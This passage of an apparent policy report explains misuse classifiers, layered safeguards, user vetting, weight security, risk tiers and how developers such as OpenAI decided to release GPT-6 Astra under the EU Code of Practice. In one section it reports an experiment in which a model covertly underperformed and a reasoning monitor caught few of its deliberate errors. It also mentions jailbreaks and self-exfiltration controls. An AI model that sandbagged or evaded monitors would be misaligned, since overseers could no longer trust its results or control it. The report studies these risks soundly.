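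A second filter can reduce the workload and the intrusion. If it forwards 95% of the justified alarms and 5% of the false ones, reviewers receive 94 harmful conversations and 50 harmless ones. The company should match its response to the strength of the evidence. One alarm may be enough to stop an answer, because a user who is wrongly refused loses little, but it is not enough to close an account or contact the police.

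### When layers help

Companies usually combine several safeguards, an approach that the company calls "defense in depth" in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. How much an additional layer helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests, and a request is blocked if either filter catches it. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 25 (0.25%) get past both filters if their errors are independent. If the second filter misses half of what the first missed, 250 get through. If both filters miss the same requests, 500 get through, as many as with one filter.

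Cunningham and colleagues measured this overlap on jailbreak attempts by human testers. Two classifiers built from language models gave similar scores to the same attempts, while a probe and a classifier agreed less often. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it used less compute. Tests on past attacks may still overstate how independent the layers are, because a new attacker will search for a request that gets past all of them. A company therefore has to test attacks on the complete system rather than multiply the error rates of its parts.

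How the filters are combined also matters. In Anthropic's final system, the second classifier sees only what the probe flags, which saves money but lets through anything the probe misses. If the probe caught 99% of harmful requests and the second classifier caught 95% of those, the system would catch about 94%, slightly less than the second classifier could catch alone. If either filter can block a request on its own, false refusals add up, so two filters that each wrongly block 0.1% of requests can together wrongly block up to 0.2%.

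SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's model would help people evade biological screening. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused. Versions with all the production safeguards refused every time, so the classifiers were making up for a failure in the model's own training. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

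### Images, accounts, ages and marks

The digital fingerprints that developers use to clean training data can also find known abuse images among the pictures that pass through a service. A fingerprint changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture. False matches are rare, and nobody has to look at the picture to make the comparison. Newly generated images aren't on any list of known images, so matching on an AI service mainly catches people who upload known abuse images, for instance to have them altered.

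Detecting new images requires a classifier, and the low base rate is again a problem. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a technical description of a classifier for child sexual abuse material. It covers the classifier's precision, the share of alarms that are correct, both on a fixed dataset and in live use. Both measurements are necessary because a classifier that is precise on a dataset full of abuse images may raise mostly false alarms where such images are rare.

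Account monitoring can detect misuse that isn't visible in any single request, such as an attack that someone plans through a series of harmless-looking questions. It also needs a higher standard of proof. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm and an 8% chance of three or more. In practice, false alarms are concentrated on certain people, and a virologist might trigger one every week. Banning users after three alarms would therefore remove many legitimate users unless a person reviewed each case and the user could appeal. Bans also do little to stop someone who can open a new account in minutes.

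Age checks let a company turn off sexual content or limit emotional role-play for children. If the service only asks for a date of birth, a child can easily enter a false one. Checking an identity document is more reliable, but the company then holds sensitive data about every adult who wants to use the service. Estimating age from a face or from past conversations avoids the need for a document but produces errors, especially near the age limit. None of these checks protects a child whose picture an adult uploads.

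Marks help people recognise AI-made content after it has left the service. A company can attach a signed record to a file, or build a faint pattern into the pixels, sound or choice of words that a detector can find. A screenshot removes the record, and rewriting a text can destroy the pattern. A mark is good evidence that a picture came from a particular tool, but a picture without one may still be AI-made, since many tools add no mark. Marks are more useful against deception than against humiliation, because a voter may distrust a video labelled as synthetic, but a fake nude harms the person in it even if everyone knows it is fake.

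### Why some abilities are only for vetted users

In biology and cybersecurity, an attacker and a defender may send the same request. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive work. Alfano and colleagues treated writing a fix for a flaw as harmless and releasing a self-spreading program as harmful. They judged scanning a network, or testing whether one can break into it, by its purpose. A classifier can't reliably infer that purpose from the request, because an attacker can claim to own the network.

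Checking who is making a request can help distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers want help exploiting a software flaw. A filter that blocks all such requests stops everyone in both groups. A vetting process that admits 90% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers gives access to 8,910 defenders and five attackers. A filter based only on the text of the requests could not achieve this if both groups wrote the same thing.

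OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for the company's life-science model. Such access programmes are needed more as models become more capable. OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

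Companies that vet users will find it easiest to approve staff of large laboratories and well-known security firms. Students, independent researchers and people in countries with weak institutions may wait longer or be rejected, even though small organisations often have the least protection against attacks. Companies still have to monitor approved users, because a few attackers will pass the vetting.

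### Anthropic's pause

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) attributes the pause to classifiers that were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them (Amodei, 2026).

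The good results from January concerned questions about weapons in conversation. A filter also has to become stricter as the model behind it becomes more capable. If a new model doubles the chance that a harmful answer leads to a successful attack, the filter must miss half as many harmful requests to keep the risk the same. Hacking adds the problem of dual use. Alfano and colleagues write that AI models found critical flaws in widely used software in October 2026 and that cyberattacks increased.

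The pause has already delayed some launches, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a promise would be. It also shows that the timing of a model's release can depend on its filters. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the release is justified unless Anthropic publishes the standard, for example a maximum success rate for attacks by experts given a fixed amount of effort.

### If someone steals the model

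All of these measures depend on the company controlling the computers that run the model. If someone steals the parameters, the closed model becomes an open-weight one for the thief and anyone the thief shares it with.

Commitment 6 of the Code requires developers to protect their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. A company first sets a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to resist. These must include insiders, non-state outside groups, and any other attackers the company expects. The Code doesn't name foreign governments, so a company has some room to decide whether it expects them.

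Appendix 4 then lists what the protection has to achieve, with a measure for each objective.

- The company keeps a register of every device that stores the parameters, and encrypts them in storage and in transit.
- It decrypts them only for legitimate use, in memory that keeps nothing once the power is off.
- It restricts access to approved people and software, and checks the list at least every six months.
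- It does background checks on people who could reach the parameters, and isolates models so that they can't copy themselves out.
- It has its defences tested, with outside reviews where appropriate.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It can also introduce the measures in stages as its models become more capable.

Limiting how fast data can leave the system is one of the simpler measures, and it works because a large model's parameters take up so much space. Copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second but 93 days at one megabit per second, which gives a security team far more time to notice.

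The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption makes sense if the downloadable model is better at every dangerous task, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker one. But a model can be weaker in general and stronger in virology, and the exemption doesn't specify how to compare such models. The exemption will also cover more closed models as open-weight models improve.

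Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic, separately from its pause on releases, postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve "the security guarding its model weights". Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

### Over-blocking, surveillance and lawful speech

A refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500,000 refusals in a billion requests, spread unevenly across users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so a biologist may be refused every day while most users never are. Companies could show this disparity by publishing false refusal rates by profession and subject. For weapons, false refusals are probably acceptable because the blocked material is narrow and vetted access can restore it to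 people who need it. They are harder to justify when a filter on sexual content stops a teenager from asking about abuse.

The objection about surveillance applies more to some measures than others. A probe can score an answer, block it and keep no record. Account monitoring requires a stored history, and human review means a stranger reads what someone wrote in confidence, perhaps about an illness or a marriage. People who expect this may stop asking for help. A company can reduce the harm by deleting unflagged conversations quickly, requiring two independent alarms before anyone reads a conversation, and recording which employees read it. It can't fully remove the conflict between privacy and safety, because detecting an attacker who works slowly requires stored records.

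Protecting lawful speech is the hardest problem. Anthropic can adapt its classifiers quickly by rewriting their rules, which is useful when a new weapon appears. But a company under pressure from a government could use the same method to block criticism of that government, and users would see only an unexplained refusal. Publishing the categories of blocked content, but not the details that would help attackers, would make such a change easier to notice.

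Hate speech and falsehoods also lack the clear boundaries that make a weapons filter workable. The same slur can appear in an insult, a court report or a novel. A filter can check a claim about polling hours against an official list, but no such list exists for a claim about which party ruined the economy. Companies have good reason to block false voting instructions and direct incitement to violence. Filtering every answer for other hate speech and falsehoods would remove a lot of lawful argument and satire, and people could still write most of the falsehoods themselves.

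## How developers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Some risk remains after a company has added its safeguards, because no filter stops every attack and no test measures a risk exactly. The company then has to decide whether to release the model. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, each company writes its own criteria for this decision in advance and has to follow them. Neither the AI Act nor the Code sets a maximum level of risk.

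### Tiers and margins

A risk tier is a level of danger that a company describes in advance, usually by what a model can do. In Measure 4.1, Samwald and colleagues require companies to define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, although companies may add propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level, so the company has to plan for the next dangerous ability before a model acquires it. The company's Framework must also outline the safeguards that each tier requires.

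METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, includes a measurable tier for cyber offence. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company must secure the model's parameters against most malicious attackers before it develops such a model. Before release, it must arrange to check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these definitions.

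Companies must use tiers for the four specified risks. For any other systemic risk, a company may use different criteria if tiers don't suit that risk. For example, a company that lists intimate images as a systemic risk could promise to withhold an image feature if testers using photographs of volunteers obtain a nude picture more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The company must also allow a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests understated its abilities, or the safeguards fail. Suppose a tier begins at a 50% success rate, and the company's earlier tests understated success rates by 10 points. A sensible margin would treat a score of 40% as reaching the tier. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so companies choose its size.

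Developers must judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately. Four independent risks that each carry a 1% chance of disaster together carry an almost 4% chance of at least one disaster, which may be too high even if each 1% is tolerable.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed with a model's development, internal use or release only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. A company with lenient criteria for acceptable risk will rarely have to take these steps.

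### What the AI Office and the public can read

Commitment 7 requires the company to explain its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The most important part is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The company must also name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, if the justification depends on nobody having published a reliable jailbreak, and someone then publishes one, the company must update the report.

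Most of the rest is evidence:

- how the company built the model, how it expects people to use it, and which requests the model should refuse;
- the results of all relevant tests, and how testers drew out the model's abilities;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

For each relevant test, the company includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the company from picking flattering examples, but if the grader made mistakes in 10% of cases, five samples would include none of those mistakes 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

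The company normally gives the office the report by the day of release, redacted only where national security laws require it. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the company provides an interim version with the justification but not the full test results. A model can therefore be on the market for three weeks before the office sees most of the evidence.

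The public gets less information, because companies must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive details. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on the frameworks that companies choose to publish and on system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

### Five published frameworks

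OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the public summary of its framework under the Code. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN risks and loss of control. A model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year is a strength, since a new model can't look harmless merely because competing models are dangerous too. OpenAI uses test scores as indicators and then makes a "holistic judgment".

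The document has a heading for harmful manipulation but no tiers under it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it. The missing tiers are hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1, which requires them for all four specified risks, although the full version sent to the AI Office may contain more. OpenAI had already moved persuasion out of its older Preparedness Framework. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it relies instead on rules for the model's behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that persuasion partly requires a response from society, but thinks OpenAI should still track it.

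Google's framework does include manipulation among its "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google told Axios that its tests include studies with human participants. This weakens OpenAI's case for leaving the risk to monitoring, although Google's definition doesn't specify how large a "substantial" change is. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) an improvement but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement.

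Anthropic has moved away from fixed commitments. The first version of its policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) consists mainly of recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, rules for regular Risk Reports and a section on governance, with notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and says the rewrite broke promises that people had relied on. In a forum debate, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees calling the old policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should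 hold the company to. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November shows that a flexible policy still allows restraint, but outsiders can't hold the company to a pause without a promise to make one.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, including Meta, which refused to sign the Code, and xAI, which signed only its safety chapter. Meta's 2025 framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Under this framework, Meta stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario that the company can't prevent, and withholds the model if it would significantly help without making the scenario possible. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold for stopping development hard to reach once a rival's model has the same ability.

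xAI's framework of August 2025 gives numbers. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. These criteria are easy to check, but the first measures how often the model refuses and leaves open how dangerous its knowledge is. It is also lenient. At a 5% success rate, someone who made 14 independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting an answer. Neither number concerns the sexual images that Grok began producing in huge numbers a few months later.

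| Developer | Risks with tiers or limits | How the company measures them | What follows | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control | Indicator tests, then expert judgement | More safeguards, or no release | Usage policies and system-card scores |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, misalignment and automated AI research | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment | Safeguards and a decision on acceptability | Separate responsibility policies |
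| Anthropic | Catastrophic risks, assessed in Risk Reports | Tests and written arguments | Safeguards suited to the assessed risk | Usage policy and system-card scores |
| Meta (2025) | Cyber, chemical and biological | Whether the model enables a threat scenario | Safeguards, no release, or a halt to development | No tier |
| xAI (2025) | Biological and chemical misuse, dishonesty | Rates of answers and dishonesty | No release above the limit | No numerical limit |

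### Harmful content without a limit

None of the five frameworks has a tier for fake intimate images, child sexual abuse material or hate speech, and they cover falsehoods only as part of manipulation. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes California's thresholds for deaths and damage in a single incident. Harm spread across thousands of separate victims does not easily fit those thresholds.

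Companies handle harmful content such as fake nudes mainly through usage policies and test scores. A usage policy binds the customer, so a user who makes a fake nude may lose their account, but the company has not promised to withdraw the feature if thousands of users do the same. With risk tiers, the company commits itself by announcing what it will do when a model reaches a given tier.

Test scores don't bind a developer that hasn't said which scores would stop a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model's responses complied with the company's content policies in difficult conversations based on real use. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI writes that these tests ensure the model meets its "safety bar", but doesn't give a number for that bar. Two smaller models released later did slightly worse than their predecessors,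 one on extremism and the other on sexual content involving minors. OpenAI noted that neither difference was statistically significant. This is a fair reason not to read much into them, but it doesn't rule out a real decline, and OpenAI had not announced how large a decline would have stopped the release.

The EU's new ban sets an external limit on child abuse material and on sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. Under the Code, a company that decides hate speech and untargeted falsehoods aren't systemic risks doesn't have to set any limit for them. It could still publish one, such as the highest rate of false voting instructions it would accept before an election.

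### From test results to release: GPT-6 Astra

Four weeks before releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applied a safety margin by treating this uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards before it had proof.

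A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a browser build in 29 hours. The experts then found that the build lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

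Tests by the security company Irregular gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not get into any fully hardened target. OpenAI took the cautious reading of the evidence and still classified Astra as Critical.

The lower level for biology is "High", at which a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, with thresholds based on experts' scores. Because Astra refuses to answer some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculated the model's score with every refusal counted as correct.

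| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With refusals counted as correct, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High. It passed none of the four thresholds for Critical, which concerns help with new and highly dangerous threats. The Critical thresholds are much less certain. OpenAI calls three of them difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

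Treating the low scores as evidence of limited ability also assumes that Astra tried its best. When OpenAI told the model to do badly on a multiple-choice test and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. This makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, although the experiment doesn't show that Astra held back without being told to.

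OpenAI then assessed the safeguards. With them in place, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red teams found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's automated search found new ways to get the model to help with hacking. The company added countermeasures and limited the most sensitive abilities to vetted users.

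Staff described all this in an internal report, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used to make a recommendation. The company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The system card explains the classification in detail but gives much less detail about this last step. It sets no minimum refusal rate, so a reader can't tell whether refusing 82.9% of SecureBio's requests was comfortably or barely enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had similarly argued that the 2025 version of the framework is not much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how much assurance safeguards must provide.

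### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

If a company's new model is no more dangerous than a suitable earlier model, called the reference model, the company does not have to use outside evaluators or give independent researchers free access. If the new model meets this standard for every identified risk, the company also does not have to update its Model Report every six months.

Without an exemption like this, companies would use scarce expertise to retest weak models. OpenAI used similar reasoning for GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model. It did not test Luna for Critical abilities because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four biology tests for the High level.

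The exemption becomes riskier when companies use it repeatedly, because it allows minor gains in capability. Suppose a company starts from one reference model and releases ten more, each scoring 2% higher than the one before. The last scores about 22% higher than the original reference, although no single gain looked important. A model can serve as a reference if it has completed the full assessment, but it is unclear whether an assessment that used the exemption counts as full. If it does, the company may use each model as the reference for the next.

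The Code offers some protection because it requires the company to add a safety margin for measurement errors and to take account of any other sign that the risk is materially greater. The AI Office could close the gap by requiring companies to compare every model with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

Another weakness is that a model can reach a benchmark's maximum score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. A far more dangerous successor would also score 100%, and the company could report no increase. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, so the AI Office should reject a comparison that relies on a test on which the older model got the maximum score.

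The choice of reference model can hide a risk, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never had a full assessment under the Code. The company must only know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

### Who inside the company owns the risk

The people who decide on a release often benefit from it, because they run the teams that built the model or the business that will sell it. Commitment 8 therefore divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The Code presumes that a company has done this properly if it follows this arrangement:

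| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership | Executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | A party such as the head of internal audit, who checks the system and informs the board |

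Making the head of research responsible for the risk makes sense because that person can change the model and can't claim that safety was somebody else's job. The arrangement works only if the risk officer has enough authority to object. The Code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. According to the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the company doesn't retaliate against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

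The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) concentrates on the division of responsibilities because that is where "the need for clarification is greatest". It interprets the legal text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist.

OpenAI's public summary assigns oversight in the EU to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides about releases. Whether the Irish board can stop a release that the leadership in San Francisco wants would be a good test of its oversight. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, gained the power in April to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This gives people outside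 management some control over who checks the company's work.

### Findings without choices

Companies still write the criteria they apply to themselves. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), Maria Federica Martino Lena argues that companies publish their findings but don't have to identify the value judgements behind them. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as correct answers. In the biology results, this decision alone moved the score for hands-on knowledge from below the threshold to above it. The choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but presented it as part of the method. Another company could make the opposite choice and describe it just as neutrally.

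Her second example is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Better tests could measure the loss of monitorability more precisely, but they couldn't show whether the benefits of release justified it.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's lifecycle where companies have to make such choices, from identifying risks to monitoring use. Companies would record each decision in it, along with the principles behind the decision. The office could then compare companies and ask why some regularly differ from the rest, but it would not prescribe the answers. She wants the next revision of the Code to include the taxonomy, and says the office could start building it now from public documents.

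Defenders of letting developers set their own criteria can reply that the science is too unsettled for regulators to set limits, and that any limit would soon be out of date. Astra's system card supports the second point. OpenAI has retired two hacking tests that it used to identify High capability because newer models had mastered them, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above. A law that based limits on those scores would have needed rewriting within a few years. Martino Lena agrees that fixed standards may be the wrong target.

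The reply is much weaker when applied to how much harm society should tolerate. A maximum acceptable increase in the chance of an epidemic would still apply after a benchmark became outdated. Choosing that maximum is also not a scientific question, since the company earns the profit from a release and other people bear most of the risk. A regulator could set the maximum and let companies change their tests as methods improve.

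For now, such a limit would be hard to enforce. Risk estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more depending on the assumptions, so a company could often meet the limit by choosing favourable assumptions. The taxonomy would make those assumptions easier to find and compare, but a company could still openly make a bad choice, and the AI Office would have to decide when to overrule it.
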